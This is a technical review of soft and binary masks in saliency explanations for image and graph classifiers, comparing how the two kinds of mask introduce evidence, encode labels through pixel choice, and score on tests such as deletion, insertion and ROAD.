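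Under the preservation objective, the risk comes instead from mask values near zero. A value of 0.02 adds almost nothing to the area penalty but leaves a trace of the pixel. Over a grey fill of 128, a pixel of 200 becomes 129.4 and a pixel of 60 becomes 126.6. A network that kept learning during the search could learn to amplify that difference.

*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) finds soft masks over the links of a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and other entities. It freezes its evaluating network because an evaluator trained together with the masks could come to rely on links with low mask values. It also adds an entropy penalty, as GNNExplainer does.

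### The claim that binary masks avoid the problem

In their survey of explanation methods for graph networks, Yuan and colleagues treat introduced evidence as a defect of soft masks. They argue that any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input, whereas a discrete mask adds no new numerical value. They therefore consider ZORRO's greedy search free of the problem, but not GNNExplainer, whose masks remain soft. They say that methods that approximate discrete masks with Gumbel-softmax largely alleviate it.

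The argument is stronger for graphs than for photographs. A chemical bond is either present or absent, so a bond with a mask value of 0.4 does not describe any molecule, whereas a pixel of brightness 196 is as ordinary as one of 200. The tabby-cat mask is harmful because of the pattern its many small changes form together, and a binary mask can form patterns too. A binary mask also introduces new pixel values into an image through the fill. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a mask value of 0 is enough to create the green region.

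Binary masks can produce unfamiliar inputs in graphs as well. Kubo and colleagues note that an explanation can be orders of magnitude smaller than the graph the network was trained on, so the network may predict poorly on it. They train a separate evaluator on graphs with missing links, dropping links more often the further they are from the entity in question. Making the mask binary therefore removes only the source of introduced evidence that Yuan and colleagues identified.

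### Binary masks for the wrong class

Gupta and colleagues tested how far masks can push a classifier towards a wrong label. They used small photographs of a ship and a bird from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The classifier gave the correct labels a probability of at least 99%, and the wrong labels, "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird, at most 0.001%. They then optimised a mask for each wrong label.

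Gupta and colleagues optimised soft masks but tested binary ones with their usual test, which greys out all but the highest-ranked pixels. They averaged the label's probability over every possible number of kept pixels. The average was 0.18 for the cat and 0.71 for the frog, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for the correct labels. Judged by this test alone, the frog mask looks like a good explanation of a prediction the classifier never made. They had used a TV penalty for these masks, so TV does not fully solve the problem.

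They propose two criteria, with names taken from logic. A method is complete if it can justify the labels that the classifier assigns, and sound if it cannot justify the others. Let f be the label's probability on the whole image and g its average probability in the binary test. Leaving aside the handling of very small probabilities,

completeness = min(g/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/g, 1)

In one photograph, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak TV penalty, the mask for "desk" gave that label an average probability of 0.70, so its completeness was 1. But the mask for "desktop computer" gave that label 0.29, more than twice the original probability, and its soundness was 0.44. With a TV weight ten times as large, the lower completeness score of the two labels was 0.97, and the lower soundness score was 0.89.

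The table gives their results for a larger CIFAR-10 test, with 1,600 images and the two most probable labels for each. The masks were learned at full resolution.

| TV weight | Completeness | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

TV lowered completeness somewhat and more than tripled soundness. The results were similar on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a TV weight of 0.01 and a 56 × 56 mask grid, both scores were 0.84. Reducing the TV weight to 0.001 cut soundness to 0.65, and using a full-resolution mask instead cut it to 0.58. Neither change raised completeness by more than 0.03. It is harder to find a smooth mask that supports a wrong label, which is a reason to prefer smooth masks regardless of how they look to people.

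Soundness scores in the CIFAR-10 table are not comparable with those on Imagenette, because the formula replaces tiny values of f with a fixed minimum, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The frog mask would have a soundness of 0.14 with the CIFAR-10 minimum and 0.001 with the Imagenette one. A method can also score well on soundness without being designed to. On Imagenette, ranking the pixels at random gave a soundness of 0.69 with a completeness of only 0.38. The masker by Phang and colleagues scored 0.84 for soundness, but it outputs the same mask for every label.

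Gupta and colleagues attribute the misleading masks to the positions of the grey pixels, which can themselves carry a signal. Their experiments do not isolate this effect, because the choice of which pixels to keep can mislead even when the grey fill adds nothing. Suppose the sign of a score determines the class, and a grey pixel contributes zero to that score wherever it is. If an image's four pixels contribute 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, the whole image scores 0.7, but keeping only the last two pixels gives −0.7 and the opposite class.

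Their theorem about TV concerns this kind of selection. It assumes a linear classifier, inputs shuffled into random order, and masks that keep one unbroken run of inputs. A long enough run is a fair sample of all the contributions, so its total very probably has the same sign as the total for the whole input. Some such run therefore supports the correct class, while none is likely to support the wrong one. The run must be longer if the total for the whole input is close to zero.

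### Labels encoded in the choice of pixels

There is clearer evidence that pixel positions alone can be enough to predict the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector chooses a few pixels, and a predictor names the class from those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image.

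One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, using one position for a 3, say, and another for a 7. A 28 × 28 image has 784 positions, and the code needs only ten. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the image fully determines the label and has at least as many pixels as there are classes, the best solution for this kind of joint training selects at most one pixel.

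To detect such codes, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels missing. The positions of the missing pixels give no information about the digit during training, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's selections fell to 11.4%, barely above chance. Selecting pixels by strict 0/1 draws did not prevent such codes. BASE-X, a comparison method that uses these draws, marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 56.9%. REAL-X, their own method, trains its predictor on random masks from the start, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

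A code of this kind needs a predictor that can learn it. Most of the mask methods above use a fixed classifier, which cannot adapt to the masker's choices. Żołna and colleagues continually train the classifier on masked images, so it could in principle learn such a code.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) formally defines when a selection encodes the label. It does so if knowing which features were selected helps to predict the label even after one knows their values. For example, an explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis might select the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Knowing which feature was selected then helps to predict pneumonia, even though neither feature's value does.

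An explanation can also be incomplete even when the features it selects are relevant. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the photograph that set the label, so its explanations never showed the role of the colour.

EVAL-X gave the REAL-X explanation a score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always selecting the same animal patch, which encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, a score that subtracts a penalty for encoded information. It reverses the order, with −0.87 for the REAL-X explanation and −0.61 for the constant one, and all of these selections are binary.

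Ordinary saliency maps also leak the class through their shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, converted gradient-based maps for CIFAR-10 into binary masks and trained a new classifier on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. A classifier trained only on photographs would probably extract much less information from the masks, because it hasn't been trained to read them.

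Rong and colleagues divide the information that a masked image carries about the class into three parts:

total = pixel information + mask information − correction

The pixel information is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask. The mask information is what the mask reveals on its own. The correction is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the masked image. With a constant grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the correction is zero and all the mask information counts towards the total. A fill that hides the mask makes the correction larger, which cancels most of the mask information.

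### Faded pixels and sharp cut-outs

Both kinds of mask give the classifier images unlike the photographs it was trained on. A soft mask that fades a region halfway to grey halves its contrast but keeps all its edges. A classifier may tolerate that well and still depend on the region, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out for partial changes in general in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The mask then understates the region's importance. A binary cut-out removes the content but adds a sharp border and a patch of the fill.

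Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how the added borders affect a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed 16 × 16 squares in different orders and averaged the accuracy over the share of squares removed. With a grey fill, accuracy fell faster when they removed squares in random order (an average of 0.240) than when they removed the most important squares first (0.374), the opposite of what one would expect. Scattered black squares make a picture resemble a maze or a crossword, which are both ImageNet classes.

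They also tried layer masking, their own technique, which keeps the fill out of the network's computation. With it, the averages were 0.577 for the random order and 0.484 for the most important squares first. The second was lower, as expected. Without layer masking, the pattern of squares had apparently done more harm than losing the most important content.

A mask's outline can also help the classifier. Cutting sunglasses exactly out of a photograph leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared exact cut-outs with a control in which they divided each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The control hides the same area without revealing the object's outline. Accuracy should be higher with the control because much of the object is visible again.

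For sunglasses and obelisks, that advantage was much smaller with a black or grey fill than with layer masking. Evidently the classifier still got a clue from the filled region. The fill's colour may have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For other classes, the colour was misleading. When the prairie grouse, a brown bird, was blacked out, the classifier often predicted "black grouse". These results come from exact binary masks and a fixed classifier, so they count directly against the idea that binary masks avoid introducing evidence into images.

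A soft border should weaken the outline. A sharp border between an image pixel of brightness 200 and a grey fill of 128 is a jump of 72, while a border spread over four equal steps has jumps of 18. Filters that respond to edges would react less to the gradual border, although the silhouette would remain.

Training the classifier on images with grey patches is another partial remedy. It made the ResNet-50 much less sensitive to missing squares, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the outline of the sunglasses still influenced its predictions. This training also changes the classifier, so it can't help explain one that already exists.

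### Fills, jitter and layer masking

A blurred fill limits faint patterns because it stays close to the original image. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and its blurred version 190, a mask value of 0.98 lowers the pixel's brightness by only 0.2. Smooth areas hardly change, so a mask cannot draw patterns on them. Blur also avoids a jump in colour at the border of a cut-out. But Dabkowski and Gal note that blur removes little evidence from images with few fine details, such as seashores and mountains.

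Random fills prevent a mask from relying on one contrast. Dabkowski and Gal draw a new fill each time they apply a mask, using a blurred copy of the image half of the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. They report that this greatly improved their masks. Gupta and colleagues fill the removed area with other training images, using ten at each step. Compared with a grey fill, this raised completeness from 0.64 to 0.84 and soundness from 0.76 to 0.84 on Imagenette, even though the tests used a grey fill.

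The benefit should be greatest for faint patterns, whose effect depends on the exact difference between image and fill at each pixel. With a binary mask, a random fill removes the clue that a fixed colour would give, but the outline of the filled region remains.

A generated fill can hide the mask's outline by continuing the surroundings across the hole, but it may also restore what the mask was meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the generator may draw another snout because that is the most likely completion. The score then stays high, and the snout appears unimportant.

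Rong and colleagues use a simpler fill that needs no generator. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. A small network trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no errors with a constant fill, but the new fill was much harder for it to detect.

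This fill also made evaluation more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. When they did not retrain the classifier, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with the new one. They call the resulting test ROAD. The remaining disagreement may not be an error, since a method can be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones.

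Jitter counters only fine patterns. During the search, Fong and Vedaldi randomly shift the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask. In the chessboard example, a one-pixel shift moves the fading from the helpful pixels to the harmful ones, which raises the log-odds by 10 instead of lowering them. Over many random shifts, the two effects cancel. But if a hole is 60 pixels wide, a three-pixel shift leaves nearly the same content covered and the hole's outline unchanged.

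Layer masking handles the covered area inside the network. Before each convolution, it sets the covered positions to zero, then fills a narrow strip along the border with averages of the visible neighbours to avoid a sudden edge. It then updates the mask, marking an output as visible if it depended on at least one visible input. The final averaging step ignores the covered positions. With half of the squares removed at random, the ResNet-50 was still over 70% accurate.

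Balasubramanian and Feizi define layer masking for binary masks, because each position must be either processed or left out. Using it on a soft mask means choosing a cut-off first. Layer masking also requires access to the network's layers, whereas changing the fill or adding jitter does not.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to its evaluation on three ImageNet classifiers because standard insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues use ROAD alongside a deletion test for SEAMS. ROAD replaces whole pixels in order of importance, so it reduces leaks through shape, but it never tests the classifier on the partly faded image that SEAMS used to optimise the mask. A good ROAD score therefore cannot rule out that faint patterns contributed to the classifier's score during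 the search.

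## What is lost when a soft mask is turned into a binary one?

Thresholding discards the exact mask values and the order of the pixels on each side of the cut-off. Scores on most published tests don't depend on the exact values, and some don't depend on much of the order either. The same thresholding can therefore change one score a lot and leave another unchanged.

### What each test uses

The most common tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of mask value, highest first, and records the class score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of score against the share of pixels removed. A low area is good because the score should fall early. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so the score should rise early and a high area is good.

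The deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking of pixels by saliency. *Learn to Rank* (2026) represents this ranking as a series of binary masks, in which the k-th mask selects the k highest-ranked pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled the values of one saliency map to make it increasingly concentrated. The versions looked very different but had identical deletion and insertion scores.

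In their main deletion benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues remove the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k most relevant pixels gives the same image as removing all the others. If both tests fill in missing pixels the same way, this kind of deletion produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

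ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours, also uses the order of the pixels. It can remove pixels from either end of the ranking, or keep a fixed share, such as the top 10%, and report the class probability. The fixed-share result depends only on which pixels are in that share.

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a saliency metric that needs no fill. It crops the image to the tightest rectangle around the kept region, resizes the crop to fit the classifier, and computes

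s = ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. A crop with a = 0.25 and p = 0.8 gives −1.16. If one stray pixel in a corner stretches the rectangle to a = 0.8 and p rises to 0.85, the result is −0.06. Mask values inside the rectangle have no effect.

Localisation error measures how well a mask matches boxes that people drew around the object. Dabkowski and Gal threshold the mask at 0.5 and draw the tightest box around the result. The mask fails if that box's overlap with every human-drawn box (shared area divided by combined area) is 0.5 or less. The classifier isn't run on altered images. Sarpong and Commey warn that such tests conflate agreement with people and agreement with the model. If a classifier relies on the background, a mask that correctly shows this will score badly.

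Pixel average precision also relies on human annotation, but compares pixels instead of boxes. At each cut-off, precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the mask selects. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is usually computed by pooling the pixels of all images and applying the same cut-offs to them, so it depends on how pixels rank across images as well as within each one.

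Suppose an object covers 30% of an image, and a binary mask selects 60% of the object with a precision of 0.9. The only other cut-off selects the whole image with a precision of 0.3, so the score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. A soft mask might have the same region above 0.5, plus weaker values that raise recall to 0.9 with a precision of 0.8. Its score would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.81. Thresholding the soft mask at 0.5 would lower the score by 0.15.

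| Test | Runs the classifier on altered images | What it uses from the mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion and deletion | yes | order of all pixels |
| ROAD, full range | yes | order of all pixels |
| ROAD, top 10% kept | yes | which pixels rank in the top 10% |
| Crop metric | yes | rectangle around the thresholded region |
| Localisation error | no | rectangle around the thresholded region |
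| Pixel average precision | no | order of pixels, usually across all images |

### Ties in a ten-pixel image

A binary mask has only two values, so a test that ranks every pixel has to break ties. For example, a row of ten pixels might have contributions to the class score that add up to 1. Thresholding the soft mask at 0.5 gives the binary mask in the last row.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
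| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Soft mask | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Binary mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With straight lines between the recorded scores, a pixel that contributes g and disappears at step j adds g · (j − 0.5)/10 to the deletion area. The soft mask removes pixels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 9 in that order, which gives 0.165. The binary mask's area depends on the tie-breaking rule:

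| Rule for ties | Deletion area (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Right to left | 0.175 |
| Random order, on average | 0.25 |
| Left to right | 0.325 |

If the test breaks ties from left to right, it removes pixel 5, the most important one, only after the other three kept pixels, and it removes pixel 9 ninth. All three rows use the same binary mask and classifier. A sorting routine may break ties by position in the array, in which case the tie-breaking rule is an implementation detail that nobody chose deliberately.

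Another option is to remove all tied pixels at once and draw a straight line between the scores before and after. Here that also gives 0.25, but it can differ from the random average for a classifier whose score is not a simple sum. A program may also skip the pixels whose value is zero. *A matter of attitude* (2023) tests gradient maps with some values set to zero, and its deletion curve went flat after about half the pixels because only zeros remained. In the ten-pixel example, stopping when only zeros remain would leave pixel 9 in place and give an area of 0.22 with the right-to-left rule.

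Thresholding can also improve the score. If the soft mask had ranked the four kept pixels in reverse, with pixel 2 highest and pixel 5 lowest, its area would be 0.285. Thresholding the mask and breaking ties at random would lower the area to 0.25. The lost order is valuable only if it was roughly right, and the preservation and deletion objectives don't ensure that it is.

Ties between mask values can make the insertion metric favour large masks. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, proves this for nearly binary masks under certain conditions, including a shared underlying order of importance. It notes that real methods rarely meet these conditions perfectly. It also argues that the deletion metric is resistant to this effect.

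A simple case shows how the effect can arise. Suppose four of ten pixels belong to an object, and the score is 1 if at least three object pixels are visible and 0 otherwise. One mask marks two of the object's pixels and another marks all four. During deletion, the score drops to 0 at the second step for both masks, so both have an area under the curve of 0.15. During insertion, the score reaches 1 at the third step for the larger mask, giving an area of 0.75. The smaller mask leaves the other eight pixels tied, so the third object pixel is inserted at the fifth step on average, giving an area of 0.55.

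*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related trade-off for saliency maps that are not binary. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, a finer grid, which gives a sharper map, improved the deletion score, while a coarser grid improved the insertion score. Averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off.

### Sparse masks and fixed budgets

A mask can have this problem without being exactly binary. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS on 100 images with different numbers of steps. Higher values are better in every column because their deletion test removes the least relevant pixels first.

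| Optimisation steps | Deletion | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 500 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

Running the search for ten times as many steps raised the deletion score by 3.4 points, but the class probability measured on the top 10% of pixels fell by 6.5. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the fall to sparsity. A longer search leaves fewer pixels with substantial values, so the mask ranks fewer pixels, and a test that keeps a fixed number of them has to include some that the search discarded.

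The sizes of their masks make this plausible. In a separate experiment with 2,000 steps, masks for the class probability of a larger vision transformer ended with an average budget of 0.015. A mask's average value can't exceed its budget, so the top 10% of pixels in a mask with that budget have an average value of at most 0.15. SEAMS never sets a pixel to exactly 0, so the pixels near zero can still be ranked, but their ranking hardly affects the loss that the search minimises.

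The table doesn't prove the explanation, though. Nearly all of the fall at 10% comes between 200 and 500 steps, and the table doesn't give the masks' sizes at each stage. Deletion also fills removed pixels with the channel average, while ROAD uses neighbouring pixels, so sparsity may not be the only reason their results differ.

The location of the surplus pixels matters too. As a control, Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels at random positions and applied ROAD. A small vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 13.5% when they kept a solid box of the same size in the centre of the image. ROAD's fill can largely rebuild an image from evenly scattered pixels, but not from one block. If a program fills the quota with scattered pixels, a sparse mask's score may therefore rise by many percentage points for reasons unrelated to the region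 it kept. Filling the quota row by row from the top of the image would raise the score much less.

It would be better to settle such ties with evidence from the classifier. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) divide an image into 256 patches and estimate each patch's effect from random binary masks. This estimate is sparse and often gives many patches exactly zero, so they compute a second one from the same masks, the average class probability with the patch present minus the average with it absent. They smooth the second estimate, scale both to a maximum size of 1, and add the second to the first with a weight of 0.15. This breaks ties, but it can also swap two patches whose scaled first estimates differ by less than 0.3.

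### Recovering an order from several binary masks

A binary mask has no single highest point, which is a problem for the pointing game, a test of whether the highest point of a saliency map lies on the object. Fong and colleagues therefore ranked pixels by computing binary masks of four sizes, from 2.5% to 20% of the image on one dataset and from 1.8% to 10% on another, and adding them up. Each pixel's score, from 0 to 4, is the number of masks that include it.

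In the ten-pixel example, the best masks with one, two and four pixels are {5}, {5, 4} and {5, 4, 3, 9}. Adding them gives pixel 5 a value of 3, pixel 4 a value of 2, pixels 3 and 9 a value of 1, and the rest 0. If ties are broken at random, the deletion area is 0.175, compared with 0.225 for the four-pixel mask alone and 0.16 for a perfect order, so the three masks together recover most of what the single binary mask loses.

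Summing the masks from the sweep ranks patches well when each mask contains the previous one. In the earlier three-patch example, the best single patch is A, but the best pair is B and C, and the third mask contains all three. Each patch appears in two masks, so the sum leaves them tied. The sweep found the best mask of every size, but no single ranking of the patches can reproduce all three masks.

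Fong and colleagues also smoothed the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side, or 20 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. Smoothing breaks the remaining ties by position. A pixel in the middle of a region gets a higher value than one near its edge, even if the classifier depends more on the edge. The smoothed map is suitable for choosing a point inside an object, but the order it gives to previously tied pixels is not evidence of which ones matter more to the classifier.

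### Choosing the cut-off

Thresholding a soft mask is safer if the resulting region still has the same effect. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images. They blurred their deletion masks further, thresholded them at cut-offs from 0 to 0.95, and replaced the resulting regions with a constant colour, noise or blur. With all three fills, the class probability fell quickly as the cut-off rose. Regions produced by cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part that the original mask had marked.

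The extra blur and the new fills make it unlikely that the masks worked only through faint patterns. But a higher cut-off removes more of the image, so the probability would eventually fall for any mask. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the soft mask's effect is lost by thresholding, which would require comparing soft and binary masks of the same area.

In a separate localisation test, Fong and Vedaldi compared three rules for turning a heat map into a region. Value thresholding keeps every pixel above a fixed level. Energy thresholding keeps the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share of the map's total. Mean thresholding keeps pixels above a multiple of the map's average. They used held-out images to choose the best setting for each rule.

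| Rule | Best setting for the learned masks | Localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 0.10 | 44.0% |
| Energy | 0.95 | 43.1% |
| Mean | 0.5 | 43.2% |

The three settings can select the same region, although they look unrelated. In the ten-pixel soft mask, the values add up to 3.7 and average 0.37. All three settings keep pixels 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only pixels 2 to 5. A box around the larger set would run from pixel 2 to pixel 9, twice the length of the box around the smaller one. Low cut-offs probably suit localisation because people draw boxes around whole objects, while a deletion mask marks only the part whose removal makes the score collapse.

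The choice of rule changed the error of the learned masks by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for excitation backpropagation, a method that traces the class score back through the network. The error of a nearly binary mask should change little, because most cut-offs select almost the same region. But a small change doesn't prove that a mask is nearly binary, since the error of Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heat maps, changed by only 0.6 points.

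Fong and Vedaldi also used the soft values directly, to test whether faces matter more to the classifier than feet. They took 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animals and averaged the mask values in a 5 × 5 window around each labelled eye and foot. Eyes had lower values than feet in all 76 classes, so the deletion masks removed eyes more strongly. The average ratio of foot values to eye values was 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison.

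In a single image, thresholding would erase the difference in mask value between an eye and a foot whenever both values fell on the same side of the cut-off. Over many images, binary masks could still reveal the difference by removing eyes more often than feet. Thresholding therefore loses more information for someone who wants to understand one prediction than for someone who studies a whole class.

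### Tests that use the values

Gomez and colleagues propose two kinds of test that take a map's values into account. Sparsity is the largest value divided by the average, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. Deletion correlation measures how closely the value of each removed area correlates with the drop in score that its removal causes, and insertion correlation does the same for added areas and the rise in score.

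In the ten-pixel example, thresholding lowers the deletion correlation from 0.91 to 0.75 because the binary mask gives pixels 2 and 5 the same value, although their contributions differ eightfold. Real maps have lower correlations even before thresholding. For six ways of making saliency maps for a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, Gomez and colleagues found deletion correlations from 0.31 to 0.57 and insertion correlations from −0.12 to −0.04. If the soft values hardly reflect the pixels' effect on the score, thresholding can't lose much of that information.

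Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, is stricter. It uses the map to predict how much the score will change when the input changes, then averages the squared error. A mask that ranks every pixel correctly can still have high infidelity if its values are on a different scale from the score.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) develops soft versions of the sufficiency and necessity tests for text classifiers. The usual hard versions keep or remove the highest-ranked words or word fragments entirely. The soft versions can remove part of a word by setting some of the numbers that represent it in the model to zero. The soft sufficiency test keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's importance score, so a word with a score of 0.4 keeps about 40% of its numbers. The soft necessity test keeps each number with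 a probability of one minus the score.

Zhao and Aletras judged the tests by how often each one preferred a real explanation to a random one, using four text datasets and five explanation methods. The soft versions raised this rate from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency and from 0.394 to 0.529 for necessity, and did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. The rates are still low, because a coin flip would reach 0.5 if the tests never produced ties. Zhao and Aletras also assume that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is likely but not certain in every case.

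A later paper, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), uses both versions and describes the soft ones as more robust. It divides every score by a random baseline's score. A correction like this is necessary because an explanation that gives every word a score of 1 passes both soft tests perfectly, since it keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test and removes all of it in the necessity test.

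A similar test for images could keep each pixel with a probability equal to its mask value, without a cut-off or a tie-breaking rule. For a binary mask, this would be the same as the ordinary hard test. A fair comparison would have to match the masks' total area. In the ten-pixel example, the soft mask preserves an average score of 0.835 with an area of 3.7, and the binary mask preserves 0.9 with an area of 4. This difference is weak evidence about the value of soft masks, because the binary mask also keeps more of the image.

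### Are crisp masks easier to read?

The case for binary masks often rests on readability. Trędowicz and colleagues say that the narrow transition region makes their masks easy to interpret. Dabkowski and Gal say their localisation boxes are about as interpretable as boxes drawn by people, but they base this on the crop metric, which measures a classifier's response, not how well people understand the boxes. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a more focused map may be easier to understand, but add that this still needs testing with people.

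Trędowicz and colleagues applied SEAMS to photographs of premature babies' retinas and showed each soft mask next to a binary version. They report that, on expert inspection, the masks highlight clinically relevant vessels and borders. This is evidence that the marked structures make medical sense, but it doesn't show whether doctors understand the classifier better with the soft masks or the binary ones.

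Gomez and colleagues describe two tasks from earlier user studies that could help. In one, people try to recognise an object after the researchers hide the most salient areas. In the other, people predict the network's output. The second comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because a person can recognise an object from parts that the classifier ignores.

To test directly how thresholding affects people's understanding of a classifier, researchers could show one group soft masks and another group thresholded versions of the same masks, then ask both groups to predict how the classifier will respond when certain regions are removed. They should also record how confident people are in their predictions. If binary masks raised confidence but not accuracy, people would be trusting them more without understanding the classifier any better.

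## What do direct comparisons of binary and soft masks show?

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Phang and colleagues trained the same masker to produce either soft or binary masks, and the soft masks located objects better. Among other comparisons, some favor soft masks and some favor binary masks, but nearly all of them change something besides the mask values.

### One masker, trained both ways

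Phang and colleagues added a Gumbel-softmax layer to the masker to get binary masks. The soft and binary versions used the same generated fill. For the binary version, they tried temperatures of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, each with the ordinary and straight-through forms of the relaxation, and reported the setting with the lowest localisation error.

| Classifier | Mask | Localisation error (lower is better) | Pixel average precision (higher is better) | Average mask value |
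| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | soft | 39.4% | 52.6 | 0.42 |
| Fixed | binary | 42.9% | 41.0 | 0.56 |
| Continually trained | soft | 33.6% | 56.9 | 0.47 |
| Continually trained | binary | 38.1% | 49.2 | 0.39 |

The binary masks did worse on both measures, even though there were eight binary settings to choose from and only one soft setting. Phang and colleagues point out that their soft masks were already nearly binary, so there was little to gain from forcing them to be binary. This doesn't explain why the binary masks did worse.

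The penalty weights may be one cause, because Phang and colleagues tuned them on soft masks and reused them for the binary ones. The average mask value rose by 0.14 for the fixed classifier and fell by 0.08 for the continually trained one when the masks were made binary, so the masks being compared differ in size. The noisy gradients of Gumbel-softmax may also have made training harder. Phang and colleagues report one number per setting, without a spread across training runs.

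Part of the fall in pixel average precision comes from the measure itself, which rewards graded values. Localisation error does not reward them, because the program makes every mask binary by thresholding it at its own average value, then draws a box around the largest connected piece. The binary masks' higher localisation error must therefore come from the maskers' training, not from the loss of grey values at the end.

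Both measures compare the mask with human annotations, not with the classifier's behaviour, so neither tests faithfulness. Chang and colleagues report that, on 50,000 ImageNet images, FIDO with a generated fill had a localisation error of 57.0%, compared with 46.9% for a centred box covering half of every image. But FIDO did better on the crop metric, which runs the classifier on the marked part of the image. It scored −0.021, while the centred box scored 0.414 and boxes drawn by people scored 0.392, where lower is better.

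The results with continual classifier training are even weaker evidence about faithfulness, because those masks do not explain one specific classifier. The fixed-classifier masks are for one specific classifier, but their results come from two training runs.

### FIDO against optimised soft masks

Chang and colleagues compared FIDO with Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks on 1,533 ImageNet images that a ResNet classified correctly. They replaced pixels from most to least salient and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given share. FIDO with a generated fill needed the fewest pixels. They published the result as curves, without a table of values.

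The methods in this comparison differ in their fill as well as their search. The soft masks used blur or random colours, while the best version of FIDO used a generative model, and the test filled in the removed pixels with that same model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour FIDO. They note that FIDO also did well with two other context-based fills, but that result supports using such fills rather than binary masks.

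A smaller experiment on 1,000 images allows a comparison with the same fill:

| Fill during the search | Method | Localisation error | Crop metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | soft mask | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Blur | FIDO | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| Random colours | soft mask | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Random colours | FIDO | 53.3% | 0.784 |
| Generated | FIDO | 52.1% | −0.092 |

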